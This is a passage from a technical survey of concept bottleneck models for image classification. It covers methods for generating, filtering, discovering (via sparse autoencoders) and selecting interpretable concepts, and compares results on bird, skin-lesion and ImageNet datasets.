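| 2 | 44.9% | 45.4% | 46.2% |
| 4 | 44.5% | 47.4% | 50.3% |
| 8 | 43.0% | 46.1% | 56.8% |
| 16 | 58.5% | 61.4% | 62.1% |
| All | 80.8% | 81.0% | 80.9% |

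The gain of 16.7 points with one image per class is probably mostly noise, since accuracy with the filter fell by almost eight points when the number of labelled images per class rose from one to two. About two thirds of the images in HAM10000 show ordinary moles, so always answering "mole" would beat every result in the first five rows if the test images have the same mix. With all the training data, the filter made almost no difference to accuracy.

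The score worked about as well, and sometimes better, when Kim and colleagues computed it on everyday photographs instead of skin images. It therefore seems to identify phrases that describe anything visible, whether or not it appears in skin images. One of the five highest-scoring phrases on the skin images was "nose, ears, lips, and hands", which is visual but useless for a close-up of a mole. The filter is still worth running because it takes little compute and its lowest-scoring phrases, such as "may not become apparent for years", should clearly be removed.

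A language model can also judge the candidates. Gong and colleagues ask one to give high scores only to concepts that people can identify visually, that distinguish the classes and that do not describe shortcuts such as the background. Their full method, which also differs from LaBo in how it finds candidates, averaged 87.0% over 11 datasets, compared with 85.7% for LaBo. On HAM10000, both scored 81.4%. Xie and colleagues avoid generating some unsuitable candidates by not asking about very broad categories such as "animal", which lead to properties such as "breathes" and "alive".

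### An entropy score for the whole list

Tapli and colleagues propose a test of a complete list before any training. They compute the similarity between each image and each concept with a vision-language model and standardise the scores. A softmax then turns an image's scores c₁, c₂ and so on into shares that add up to 1, and the entropy H measures how evenly those shares are spread:

pₖ = exp(cₖ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼ)

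H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

A low entropy means that a few concepts stand out. If the list has nothing to do with the images, all concepts should fit about equally badly and the entropy should be high. Because longer lists allow higher entropies, Tapli and colleagues use only the 100 highest-scoring concepts, so H is at most ln 100, or about 4.605.

The image-level version averages H over all images. The class-level version first averages the concept scores over all images of a class, then computes H for each class. Suppose a list has four concepts, and two images of melanoma have these standardised scores:

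| | Irregular border | Blue-white veil | Streaks | Dots | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Image B | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.53 |
| Average of the two | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.17 |

The maximum entropy for four concepts is ln 4, or 1.39. The image-level score is 0.53 because one concept stands out in each image. The class-level score is 1.17 because that concept differs between the two images. Neither score compares classes, so two bird species that match the same few concepts both get a low entropy, even though those concepts do not distinguish them.

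Tapli and colleagues tested the score on relevant concepts, and on the Roman law terms and random strings from their accuracy experiments. The relevant concepts were human-annotated attributes for CUB and GPT-3's concepts for the other two datasets. The main results use SAIL, a vision-language model whose scores are more spread out than CLIP's, and the supplement covers four models. Each cell below shows the image-level entropy for the relevant list, then for the Roman law list. The first number should be lower.

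| Vision-language model | ImageNet100 | CUB | Places365 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAIL | 3.660 / 4.504 | 4.305 / 4.491 | 3.077 / 4.505 |
| CLIP | 4.479 / 4.480 | 4.456 / 4.422 | 4.482 / 4.472 |
| FLAIR | 4.545 / 4.511 | 4.459 / 4.533 | 4.534 / 4.531 |
| SigLIP | 4.494 / 4.534 | 4.463 / 4.534 | 4.512 / 4.539 |

SAIL clearly separates the two lists. With CLIP, which most people building these models use, the Roman law list fits the birds and the scenes slightly better than the relevant list does, and the two tie on ImageNet100. With FLAIR, the Roman law list also fits better on two of the three datasets. Tapli and colleagues write that the score separates relevant from irrelevant concepts across all datasets and models, but their CLIP and FLAIR results contradict this. The class-level results for CUB don't resolve the discrepancy, because the figures for CLIP, FLAIR and SigLIP are identical to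 the image-level ones, probably through a copying error.

Random strings score worse than the relevant list with every model, but this may be partly because there are more of them (2,500 strings against 370 CUB concepts). If all scores were independent noise from a standard normal distribution, the top 100 of 370 would have an entropy of about 4.42 and the top 100 of 2,500 about 4.51. This difference is about as large as the gap between the CUB concepts and the random strings with CLIP (4.456 against 4.542). Real scores vary less within an image than this calculation assumes, so length may explain only part of the gap, but a fair comparison would need lists of equal length.

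Tapli and colleagues also used the score to filter a list of CUB attributes mixed with random words, which made up 25% of the list. They repeatedly removed the concept whose removal lowered the entropy most. They report that 17.9% of the removed concepts were random words, compared with 13.7% when they removed concepts at random. These percentages can't match the description, because random removal should pick random words about 25% of the time.

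The figures of 17.9% and 13.7% make sense as shares of all the random words in the mixed list. With 370 attributes, that list would contain about 123 random words. On this reading, the 70 removals in the plot include about 22 random words when chosen by entropy score and 17 when chosen at random. The entropy score therefore removed about five more random words than chance did, and the other 48 words it removed were real attributes.

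A builder can use the entropy score to compare whole lists of equal length, after checking that the chosen vision-language model separates a relevant list from an irrelevant one. Tapli and colleagues warn against using one threshold for all models. The evidence is too weak to justify using the score to choose which individual concepts to delete.

### Concepts that survive and concepts nobody proposed

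Screened lists still contain concepts that no image can show. LF-CBM's model for Places365 uses "good acoustics" to recognise a room with a stage and rows of seats. CLIP probably associates the phrase with concert halls, so the phrase passes the test for weak responses. For skin lesions in ISIC2018, De Santis and colleagues found that concept lists from language models often included non-visual items, such as "warm to the touch", and items missing from the data, such as "medical report".

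Visual concepts can also be wrong for a class. In Tapli and colleagues' bird model, the five main concepts for the cactus wren, a brown desert bird, include "a large, green head". The phrase describes a visible feature of other birds, so a filter that evaluates concepts across the whole dataset is unlikely to remove it.

Detection tests find more of these problems than text filters do. De Santis and colleagues used an object detector to label test images with the concepts a language model had proposed for VLG-CBM, then measured how well VLG-CBM predicted those labels. The average AUC was 0.62 on CUB and 0.73 on ISIC2018. The worst tenth of the concepts averaged 0.46 and 0.53, about what guessing would give. The object detector's own mistakes may have lowered these figures, especially on medical images. An expert can check each remaining concept by looking at a few dozen images and judging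 whether the concept is visible in any of them.

Removing concepts can make a list shorter and the remaining concepts clearer and easier to detect, but it cannot add information about the label. Oikarinen and colleagues found errors on ImageNet that no filter could have prevented, because none of the model's more than 4,000 concepts captured the relevant difference. For example, the model mistook a barn spider for a European garden spider. They also note that telling two species of snake apart may require fine patterns that are hard to describe in words. Search methods that ask a language model for new concepts after such errors can fill some of these gaps, if the difference can be named.

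## Finding concepts inside a trained image model

A language model can propose only concepts that people have put into words. A black-box model that tells two similar snakes apart has learned some visual difference between them, even if no one has described it. Several methods therefore take candidate concepts from the features of a trained network. These features should be detectable, because the network already computes them from the image, and they are likely to be predictive, because the network uses them to predict the label. De Santis and colleagues base their method, Mechanistic CBM, on this argument. They also hope to learn from models that match or exceed human experts, and cite earlier work in which researchers extracted concepts from the chess program AlphaZero and taught them to grandmasters.

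The argument is strongest for the raw features and weaker once a feature is turned into a concept that people can read, because the name may describe the feature poorly and a detector trained to find the named concept may not reproduce the feature.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A single unit of a network often responds to several unrelated things, so it does not correspond to one concept. A common explanation is that networks learn more concepts than they have units, and represent each concept as a direction in the space of features. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network designed to recover these directions.

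The SAE takes the backbone's feature vector a, which has n numbers, and computes a vector h of m numbers, most of them zero. It then rebuilds the features from h:

h = ReLU(W_Eᵀ(a − b_D) + b_E)

â = W_Dᵀh + b_D

W_E and W_D are weight matrices, b_E and b_D are offsets, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Each row of W_D is the direction that belongs to one unit of h. Apart from the offset, the rebuilt vector â is the sum of the active units' directions, each multiplied by how strongly its unit is active. Training minimises the following loss, averaged over the images:

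‖a − â‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term adds up the activations and pushes most of them to zero. A larger λ leaves fewer units active but makes the reconstruction worse. Training needs no class or concept labels.

Suppose a backbone has only two features but has learned three concepts: a red crown, a hooked beak and a striped wing. Their directions are (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. The backbone's first feature is positive for a red crown and negative for the other two, so it does not correspond to a single concept. An SAE with three units can use the three directions in both of its matrices, with all offsets at zero.

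| Concepts in the image | Features a | Before ReLU | Units h | Reconstruction â |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red crown, strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, −1, −1) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) |
| Hooked beak, strength 2 | (−1, 1.73) | (−1, 2, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | (−1, 1.73) |
| Both, strength 2 each | (1, 1.73) | (1, 1, −2) | (1, 1, 0) | (0.5, 0.87) |

The SAE activates the right unit and rebuilds the features exactly when the image contains one concept, but it activates the right units at half their proper strength when the image contains two. Three concepts fit into two features only because they rarely occur together, and the thousands of concepts in a real network also fit only because they rarely occur together.

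### The steps of Mechanistic CBM

De Santis and colleagues start from a trained black-box classifier and fit an SAE to its features. No single setting worked for all their datasets. They checked the reconstruction error, the number of active units per image and how often each unit was active, and they looked at the top images of randomly chosen units. They also measured how well the black-box model still works when it receives rebuilt features:

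recovered loss = 1 − [L(â) − L(a)] / [L(0) − L(a)]

L(a) is the model's loss with its own features, L(â) is its loss with the reconstructed features, and L(0) is its loss when every feature is set to zero. A value of 1 means that using the reconstruction does not increase the model's loss.

Many SAE units are active on few or no images. Mechanistic CBM removes units that are active on fewer images than a cutoff, chosen so that the recovered loss falls by no more than about one percentage point. After this pruning, the recovered loss was 89% on CUB, 99% on ISIC2018 skin lesions and 98% on ImageNet, and the classifier kept between 96% and 99% of its accuracy. These figures are the most direct evidence that the extracted units are predictive, but they depend on the units' exact activations, which contain more information than a list of named concepts marked present or absent.

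GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, then names each remaining unit. It receives the ten images that activate the unit most, with the responsible regions highlighted, and ten images that do not activate it. Five of the inactive images are random, and the other five resemble the active ones as closely as possible, so the name has to capture a detail instead of the general subject. The prompt forbids class names, and the program asks again if GPT-4.1 uses one. The program then merges names whose text embeddings have a cosine similarity above 0.98.

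De Santis and colleagues use GPT-4.1 to label about 1,000 images for each concept, then train a new detector on those labels. They don't use the SAE units themselves as concept scores because a unit's name is only a hypothesis about what it responds to.

SAE activations determine which images are labelled for each concept. Up to 500 are images that activate the concept's unit, with preference for the top 5% of activations. An equal number are images that do not activate it, half chosen at random and half chosen for their similarity to the active ones. Both groups are spread across the classes so that the concept does not become tied to one class. GPT-4.1 labels the images in grids of 25, marking the concept as present or absent in each image. For reference, it also receives a grid of the 25 images that activate the unit most strongly. The reliability of these labels is a separate question.

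The detector is a layer on top of the frozen backbone. It learns only from image–concept pairs that have a label:

L = (1/|Ω|) Σ BCE(ẑᵢₖ, zᵢₖ), summed over the labelled pairs (i, k) in Ω

Here zᵢₖ is 1 if concept k is present in image i and 0 otherwise, ẑᵢₖ is the detector's probability that it is present, and BCE is binary cross-entropy, the standard loss for yes-or-no predictions. The loss gives extra weight to the rarer answer. Finally, De Santis and colleagues freeze the detector, standardise its scores and fit a sparse linear label predictor. They choose the sparsity penalty to reach a target NCC, which is the number of concepts that account for 95% of a prediction.

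| | CUB | ISIC2018 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone features | 512 | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| SAE units | 512 | 512 | 8,192 |
| Active units per image | 7.7 | 17.1 | 39.2 |
| Concepts after pruning and merging | 278 | 73 | 2,648 |
| Naming and labelling, at $0.16 per concept | $44 | $12 | $424 |
| Labelling time, at two minutes per concept | 9 hours | 2.4 hours | 88 hours |

Naming costs about $0.02 per concept and labelling $0.14. The total cost is slightly higher than the table shows, because concepts are named before they are merged. Each training stage took 5 to 20 minutes on the two smaller datasets and 5 to 10 hours on ImageNet, using one H200 GPU. For a medical dataset the size of ISIC2018, the experts' time will cost far more than the computing.

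These models have the number of parameters expected if the concept detector is a single linear layer. Mechanistic CBM therefore has two linear layers in a row, a design that Tapli and colleagues say lets a model bypass its concepts. On ImageNet, there are more concepts than backbone features, so only the sparsity of the label predictor prevents the model from acting as an ordinary linear classifier. This is a good reason to judge the method at a low NCC.

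### Accuracy and concept detection

De Santis and colleagues compared Mechanistic CBM with LF-CBM, the version of VLG-CBM that searches every image for every concept, and Discover-then-Name CBM (DN-CBM). DN-CBM, which Rao, Mahajan and colleagues introduced in *Discover-then-Name* (2024), takes its concepts from CLIP instead of from a classifier trained for the task. The table gives accuracy at an NCC of 5.

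| Model | CUB | ISIC2018 | ISIC2018, balanced accuracy | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black-box model | 76.7% | 79.4% | 75.4% | 76.2% |
| Mechanistic CBM | 73.7% | 72.8% | 70.1% | 72.2% |
| VLG-CBM, all images searched | 69.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% | too costly to run |
| LF-CBM | 58.1% | 61.4% | 64.3% | 62.2% |
| DN-CBM, ViT-B/16 | 48.1% | 43.9% | 42.5% | 60.2% |

Mechanistic CBM comes within three points of the black-box model on birds (CUB) and four on ImageNet, but it is almost seven points behind on skin lesions (ISIC2018). Its lead over the other CBMs shrinks when predictions use more concepts. Averaged over NCCs from 5 to 30, it reaches 74.2% on CUB, against 72.3% for VLG-CBM, and the two are less than a point apart in balanced accuracy on ISIC2018. The results at an NCC of 5 are more informative than these averages because random words do well at higher NCCs.

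A model limited to about five concepts per prediction can still use many more across all its predictions. At an NCC of 5, the label predictor gives non-zero weights to 271 concepts on CUB, 47 on ISIC2018 and 2,572 on ImageNet. A dermatologist who wanted to approve the ISIC2018 skin model would have to review all 47 concepts.

Three training runs differed by only 0.1 to 0.2 points, but they all used the same concept names and labels. Changing the annotator had a much larger effect. De Santis and colleagues repeated the procedure with InternVL3.5, an open-source model that also takes images as input. Its names were more generic, so more of them merged, leaving 195 concepts for CUB, 38 for ISIC2018 and 1,768 for ImageNet. Accuracy at an NCC of 5 fell to 71.4% on CUB, 67.3% on ISIC2018 and 56.8% on ImageNet. The ImageNet result is below that of LF-CBM, whose concepts come from a language model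 that never saw the images. Poor names and labels can therefore reduce accuracy even when the source features are good.

Mechanistic CBM's concepts also appeared much easier to detect than VLG-CBM's. Their average AUC was 0.90 on CUB, compared with 0.62 for VLG-CBM, and 0.81 on ISIC2018, compared with 0.73. The worst tenth of Mechanistic CBM's concepts averaged 0.79 on CUB and 0.67 on ISIC2018.

This comparison is not entirely fair, because each method was scored on its own concepts with labels from its own annotator. GPT-4.1 labelled Mechanistic CBM's concepts using reference images, while Grounding DINO labelled VLG-CBM's concepts from the phrase alone. The test images probably differed in difficulty too. If Mechanistic CBM used the SAE to select test images as it did for training images, most of them activated the concept's unit strongly or not at all. Images with the concept would then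 be easier to tell from images without it than in a random sample.

The choice of annotator appears to affect the results. When InternVL3.5 supplied new names and labels for the same SAE, the AUC on CUB fell from 0.90 to 0.74, which erased more than half of the lead over VLG-CBM. Accuracy fell by only about two points, which De Santis and colleagues take as a possible sign of leakage. A fairer test would have the same people label both concept lists on the same random images.

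### Using the discovered units without new labels

Mechanistic CBM needs a second detector because the name given to a unit may not match what the unit detects. Other methods skip the labelling and compute concept scores directly from the network's features.

| | Source of the features | How the features are split | How concepts get names | Concept score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic CBM | Any trained classifier | SAE | GPT-4.1 compares images | New detector, trained on labels |
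| DN-CBM | CLIP | SAE | Nearest of 20,000 English words | Activation of the SAE unit |
| Selective CBM | Any trained classifier | Matrix factorisation | None needed; image crops show the concept | Similarity to the concept's direction |
| PCBM-ReD | CLIP | SAE | Language models summarise image descriptions | Weight in a reconstruction of the image |

DN-CBM uses CLIP's shared space for images and text to name the units of a trained SAE. Rao and colleagues named each unit after the word whose text vector was closest to the unit's direction, choosing from the 20,000 most frequent English words. They trained the SAE once, on about three million captioned web images, and reused the same units for four classification tasks. With the ViT-B/16 version of CLIP, DN-CBM reached 79.5% on ImageNet, compared with 80.2% for a linear classifier on CLIP's features. On Places365, both scored 55.1%.

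In those results, the model could use many concepts per prediction. De Santis and colleagues measured 60.2% accuracy on ImageNet for the same design at an NCC of 5. Much of DN-CBM's accuracy therefore seems to depend on many small contributions that no one would read. The method is still practical for a first look at a dataset because only the last layer needs task-specific training.

Schrodi, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts*, use non-negative matrix factorisation instead of an SAE. They put the features of all images into a matrix A, one row per image, and look for two smaller matrices whose product is close to it:

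A ≈ UC

Each row of C is a concept direction, and each row of U gives the amount of every concept in one image. The concept score is the cosine similarity between an image's features and the concept's direction. These similarities are almost never exactly zero, so nearly every concept would influence every prediction. Schrodi and colleagues therefore subtract a learned offset from each score and keep only the k largest for each image.

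On ImageNet, their model used 42 of its 3,000 concepts per image and reached 79.3% accuracy, compared with 79.8% without the selection step and 80.9% for the black-box model. It reached 75.0% on CUB (black-box model 76.7%) and 51.2% on Places365 (53.7%). The original VLG-CBM did slightly better on CUB and Places365, but its concept labels are assigned class by class and leak information about the class. The count of 42 is a stricter measure than NCC because it includes every concept that can affect the score of any class. By this count, VLG-CBM used 3,019 concepts per image on ImageNet. As k shrank, accuracy stayed high with the discovered directions but fell quickly when random ones replaced them, which suggests that the selection step limits leakage.

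Their concepts appear as sets of image crops. Schrodi and colleagues tried using GPT-4o to name the concepts and found the descriptions good overall but often poor for abstract and non-object concepts, so they corrected or rewrote names by hand. For specialist images, crops without names may be better at first, because a radiologist can look at ten of them and supply the proper term without being influenced by a machine's guess.

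Gong and colleagues go back to CLIP for their method, PCBM-ReD. They train an SAE and collect the top images for each unit. One language model describes these images, and another turns the descriptions into candidate concepts and scores them for visibility and relevance. A greedy search then adds one concept at a time to the set S, choosing the concept that most reduces the total error

Σᵢ min over βᵢ of ‖Iᵢ − R(S)ᵀβᵢ‖²

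where Iᵢ is CLIP's vector for image i, R(S) contains the text vectors of the chosen concepts, and βᵢ holds the weights that rebuild the image vector from them. To classify an image, PCBM-ReD writes its vector as a weighted sum of a few concept vectors, discards what is left over and applies a linear classifier to the sum. The weights are the concept scores.

Averaged over 11 datasets, PCBM-ReD was 0.4 percentage points less accurate than a linear classifier on CLIP's original features (87.0% against 87.4%). Without any labelled images, it matched CLIP's own average of 69.7%. These results are largely due to the design, which rebuilds each image vector from concept vectors. A close copy of the image vector supports nearly the same classifications as the original, whatever words describe its parts. The high accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the named concepts are in the images. The choice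 of concepts does make some difference, since lists written by a language model without the images gave lower average accuracy in the same pipeline on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and CUB. Accuracy on these three datasets changed little beyond 300 concepts.

### Names that do not fit

Rao and colleagues asked human raters whether each unit's top images had anything recognisable in common and, if so, whether the unit's name described it. SAE units did better than CLIP's original units. But when a unit's direction was far from every word in the vocabulary, the raters often found nothing consistent in its top images, so some units may not represent any concept that people recognise.

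The vocabulary also limits how precisely units can be named. Two units received the name "bridge", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. Adding "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the word list gave each unit the right name. When Rao and colleagues instead removed "bridge", the units became "prague" and "lisbon", two cities with famous bridges of these kinds. Someone building a medical model would need to replace the general word list with clinical terms, and CLIP would have to represent those terms accurately.

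*Revisiting Discover-Then-Name Concept Bottleneck Models* (Byrman, Kasteleyn and colleagues, 2025) repeated the study and found support for its core ideas, but weaker support than Rao and colleagues had reported. Many active units did not match their names. The data may explain part of the difference, since only about 68% of the links to the SAE's training images still worked, and Byrman and colleagues used a tenth of Places365. They then trained the SAE further with an added loss term that moves each unit's direction closer to the text vector of its name. This made the concepts significantly easier to interpret in a user study but slightly lowered accuracy. They stopped when the average cosine similarity between the units' directions and the text vectors was about 0.54. Giving the term more weight can bring the similarity close to 1, but the units would then represent words from the list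 more than patterns found in the network.

The problem extends beyond DN-CBM. *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that most SAE units in vision models are hard to interpret or have little controllable effect on the model's output. It also finds that the units may not include a concept the user wants. Its method deletes the poor units and adds concepts that the user specifies. Someone with an expert list can similarly keep the expert concepts that pass both tests and use discovered units only to fill the gaps.

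Builders can measure whether people agree on what a unit shows. In the user study of *Learning Bottleneck Concepts in Image Classification* (2023), participants saw test images with the relevant regions highlighted and chose the phrases that fitted best, or "none of them". The concept discovery rate is the share of answers other than "none of them". Concept consistency is the share of pairs of participants who gave the same answer. If three of four dermatologists choose "blue-white veil" for a unit and the fourth chooses "none of them", the discovery rate is 75% and the consistency is 50%, because three of the six pairs agree. A third measure compares the answers for different concepts, and a high value means that several units show the same thing.

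When Mechanistic CBM gives a unit the wrong name, the concept's score may still fit that name, because the detector is trained on GPT-4.1's judgments of whether the named concept is present. But the named concept then loses the advantages of the original unit, and it may be hard to detect or predict the label poorly. Builders who use this method should therefore run the concept-only test and the detection test on the named concepts as well.

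### Shortcuts that the model has learned

A feature can be predictive because the training data contain a shortcut. Rao and colleagues showed this with Waterbirds, a dataset where all waterbirds in the training images have water backgrounds and all landbirds have land backgrounds, but the test images mix the two. They trained a DN-CBM with five concepts per class, then removed every concept that did not describe a bird.

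| Test images | All concepts | Bird concepts only | No bird concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 98.6% | 96.8% | 95.0% |
| Waterbird on water | 93.3% | 91.4% | 85.8% |
| Landbird on water | 71.3% | 86.6% | 28.5% |
| Waterbird on land | 57.5% | 71.3% | 28.8% |
| All | 82.8% | 89.4% | 60.8% |

Removing the background concepts lowered performance by about two points on the familiar combinations and raised it by about 14 or 15 on the unfamiliar ones. Discovered concepts have an advantage here because an expert would be unlikely to list "water" as a bird feature, so an expert list would not reveal that the black-box model relied on it. But even with only the bird concepts, performance was 20 points lower for waterbirds on land than for waterbirds on water. The scores that seemed to describe the bird may still have contained some background information.

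The correction also depends on someone recognising the shortcut, which is harder in medicine. One skin model uses some concepts about skin tone to recognise ordinary moles. De Santis and colleagues, who built it, suspect that GPT-4.1 misnamed these concepts by overinterpreting the highlighted skin around a mole. The same concepts would also appear if the black-box model had learned that moles are more common on some skin tones in this dataset. Covering the surrounding skin and checking whether the prediction changes would help to distinguish these explanations.

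Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026) propose another check, in which they train several CBMs independently on the same concepts and then swap their concept detectors and label predictors. If "irregular border" has the same meaning in two models, the label predictor of one should work with the detector of the other. A large drop in accuracy suggests that the concept scores contained something specific to the original pairing of detector and predictor. For discovered concepts, it makes sense to use two different backbones, because detectors built on the same backbone can share its shortcuts and still pass the check.

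### Concepts that a specialist cannot use

A discovered concept can be predictive and still mean nothing to a clinician. For one melanoma, DN-CBM's top two concepts were "magnesium" and "ted". Mechanistic CBM recognised the same lesion from much better signs, including a blue-white veil, which dermatologists associate with melanoma. But its most important concept was "atypical irregular dark brown to black blotches with asymmetric borders and variegated pigmentation". Because this combines several signs, a dermatologist can't say whether the concept is present in a lesion with dark blotches but symmetric borders, and so can't correct its value with confidence. Splitting it into separate concepts for colour, border and symmetry would make it usable, but each would need its own labels and test.

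The phrases from Gong and colleagues have similar problems. One of the main concepts for a vascular lesion is "brown dots and globules", although one would expect a lesion made of blood vessels to have red or purple areas. PCBM-ReD was 1.8 points behind the linear classifier on the skin dataset HAM10000, more than four times its average gap. Gong and colleagues think general-purpose models may lack the vocabulary to describe skin tumours. Their 39 volunteers rated the explanations for everyday objects, food, actions, birds and flowers, so the favourable ratings do not cover medical images.

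Some concepts restate the label. PCBM-ReD explains a passion flower partly by "unique corona structures of Passiflora genus", and Passiflora is the Latin name for passion flowers. Mechanistic CBM bans class names, but it predicts the ImageNet class "bridegroom" mainly from "bride in white wedding dress holding bouquet", a concept that is visible and easy to check but describes the person next to the groom. A network trained to separate classes may well have units that respond almost entirely to one class. Builders can find these units by checking how each unit's activations are spread over the classes before naming it.

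### What a weak backbone leaves out

The method can only find concepts the network has learned. On CUB, DN-CBM had access to thousands of CLIP concepts but identified 48.1% of the birds at an NCC of 5, while Mechanistic CBM reached 73.7% with 278 concepts from a network trained on bird species. The two methods differ in other ways, but CLIP's general features probably explain much of the gap. Similarly, accuracy fell when Gong and colleagues extracted concepts from one image encoder and used them with another.

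A builder should first train the best black-box model the data allow, because the features of a model that performs poorly are a doubtful source of concepts. Even a good model may have no unit for a sign that occurs in only twenty training images, and pruning removes units that are rarely active. A pruning cutoff based on overall loss is risky when the rare cases are the dangerous ones, so it is worth inspecting the pruned units that are active mainly on rare diagnoses.

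Schrodi and colleagues also note that their method extracts concepts only from the network's last feature layer, a limit that applies to the other methods too. Earlier layers may contain simpler concepts, such as windows and wheels, that the last layer has already combined into "car". These may be easier to name and correct than the combined concept.

Small changes in an SAE's size, sparsity or training can also produce a different set of units with almost the same reconstruction error, so a unit from a single run may be an accident of the settings. Training an SAE took minutes on the bird and skin datasets, so a builder can train several with different settings and prioritize units that recur.

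## Selecting a small set from many candidates

Language models and trained networks can supply hundreds or thousands of candidate concepts, far more than a specialist can check. Selection reduces them to a set S of at most K concepts that together predict the label. The aim is to find the set that minimises

L(S) = average loss of f_S(Ĉ_S) on held-out images, with |S| ≤ K

where Ĉ_S contains the detected values of the chosen concepts and f_S is a label predictor trained on them.

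The search uses the detectors' outputs because a concept that predicts the label well but is detected poorly can add less than a weaker concept that is detected well. Leakage, where a concept's scores carry information about the label beyond the concept itself, can still make a useless concept look good. Rounding the scores to yes or no before selection limits leakage mainly when the detectors were trained on concept labels for individual images.

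There are 6.5 billion ways to choose 10 concepts from 48, too many to try them all. Every practical method therefore takes a shortcut that can miss some useful sets. Builders who already have a partly adequate expert list can start with its concepts in S and search only for what the list lacks.

### Sparse regression

The simplest method trains a linear label predictor on all the candidates, with a penalty that pushes weights to zero, and keeps the concepts whose weights survive. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Shared Concept Bottleneck Models*, use the elastic net, which minimises

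(1/n) Σᵢ CE(f(ĉᵢ), yᵢ) + λ[(1 − α)‖W‖₂² + α‖W‖₁]

CE is the cross-entropy loss, ĉᵢ contains the concept scores of image i, and W contains the weights. Penalizing ‖W‖₁, the sum of the absolute weights, sets many weights to exactly zero. The squared term spreads weight over correlated concepts. A larger λ leaves fewer concepts, so a builder can fit the model for a range of λ values and plot held-out accuracy against the number of concepts. The penalty also shrinks the remaining weights, so it helps to refit the model on the chosen concepts without it.

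With several classes, this penalty sets individual weights to zero, so a concept with zero weight for six of seven lesion types stays on the list if its weight for the seventh is nonzero. A group penalty, λ Σₖ ‖wₖ‖₂, where wₖ contains all the weights of concept k, suits this task better because it removes a concept from every class at once.

The ‖W‖₁ penalty selects almost arbitrarily among near-duplicate concepts, so changing a few training images can change which concepts are selected. Zhao and colleagues remove near-duplicates before training. They compare two concepts by the cosine similarity of their CLIP scores across the training images, keep the concept with the most near-duplicates, delete those duplicates and repeat. Their cut-off, between 0.9996 and 0.9999, has to be this high because raw CLIP scores are nearly all positive and vary little. Two unrelated concepts with a mean score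 of 0.20 and a standard deviation of 0.02 already have a similarity of 0.99. Ordinary correlation subtracts each concept's mean score, which makes a cut-off much easier to choose.

### Coverage and discriminability in LaBo

Yang, Panagopoulou and colleagues introduced LaBo in *Language in a Bottle* (2023). It selects concepts before anyone trains a label predictor. For each class y, LaBo starts with the candidates S_y that a language model wrote for that class and looks for the subset C_y that maximises

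F(C_y) = α Σ D(c) + β Σ max φ(s, c)

The α sum runs over the chosen concepts c. In the β sum, each candidate s in S_y contributes its similarity φ to the closest chosen concept.

D(c) measures discriminability. LaBo averages a concept's CLIP score over the images of each class, then divides each average by the sum of the averages to get that class's share p. D(c) is Σ p ln p, summed over the classes. It is highest, at zero, if the concept fits only one class, and lowest if the concept fits all classes equally. The β term measures coverage by comparing the concepts' text vectors. It is large when every candidate is similar to at least one chosen concept.

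LaBo adds one concept at a time, always the one that raises F most. A concept adds less coverage when similar ones are already in the set, and this property of diminishing returns makes F submodular. If a constant is added to D to keep it from being negative, the greedy search is guaranteed to reach at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the highest possible F, but there is no such guarantee for accuracy.

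D is insensitive to differences between classes when it is computed from raw CLIP scores. If a concept averages 0.28 on melanomas and 0.22 on moles, the shares are 0.56 and 0.44, and D is −0.686, compared with −0.693 for a concept that fits both classes equally. Coverage varies much more, so α has to be large for D to affect the selection. D also scores each concept alone, so three phrases that separate the same two classes can all score well. The coverage term removes phrases with repeated wording, but it doesn't remove differently worded phrases that carry the same information.

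LaBo selects concepts separately for each class, so its list grows with the number of classes. Zhao and colleagues compared several methods on the HAM10000 skin lesion dataset, using the same CLIP backbone. They report an efficiency score, accuracy / (log_k m)^0.25, where m is the number of concepts and k is the base-2 logarithm of the number of classes, rounded up. The concept counts in the table are calculated from that score.

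| Method | Concepts, approximate | Accuracy on HAM10000 |
|---|---|---|
| LF-CBM | 13 | 70.2% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 43 | 83.4% |
| LaBo | 350 | 77.1% |
| DN-CBM | 8,000 | 80.5% |
| Linear classifier on CLIP features | none | 79.8% |

With 13 concepts, LF-CBM does little better than always answering "mole". Zhao and colleagues' 43 concepts appear to do best, but some of their lead is probably leakage, because their method assigns concept labels class by class, as the original VLG-CBM does.

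### Matching the remaining error

A greedy search can also judge each candidate by what the current set still gets wrong. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar have a language model propose concepts one at a time. They discard a concept if its CLIP scores barely vary across the images, and otherwise keep it only if it lowers the cross-validated error. (The inequality in their paper points the wrong way and would keep the harmful concepts.)

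Accepting every concept that lowers the estimated error lets in too many useless ones when the list of candidates is long. With leave-one-out cross-validation and many images, a useless concept lowers the estimated error by chance about 16% of the time, so a thousand useless candidates could add well over a hundred concepts. Requiring a minimum improvement, or testing on fresh images, reduces this risk.

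Orthogonal matching pursuit is faster because it does not train a new model for every candidate. It fits the current concepts to the target and computes the residual, the part of the target left unexplained. It then adds the concept that correlates most strongly with the residual and fits again. After each fit, the residual is uncorrelated with every chosen concept, so an exact copy of a chosen concept also has zero correlation with the residual.

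### AnyBottle

Stammer and colleagues use this search in AnyBottle to select from 8,192 units of a sparse autoencoder. The target is the output of a black-box "teacher" model instead of the label. The autoencoder processes small patches of each image, and a unit's value for the whole image is its highest activation on any patch.

AnyBottle starts each round by fitting the teacher's outputs Y_T to the chosen concepts with least squares, which leaves a residual R. It takes the 200 images with the largest residuals and finds the patches that matter most to the teacher's prediction. It then compares them with the patches where the chosen concepts contribute to the correct class. Blind spots are patches that matter to the teacher's prediction but where the chosen concepts do not contribute to the correct class.

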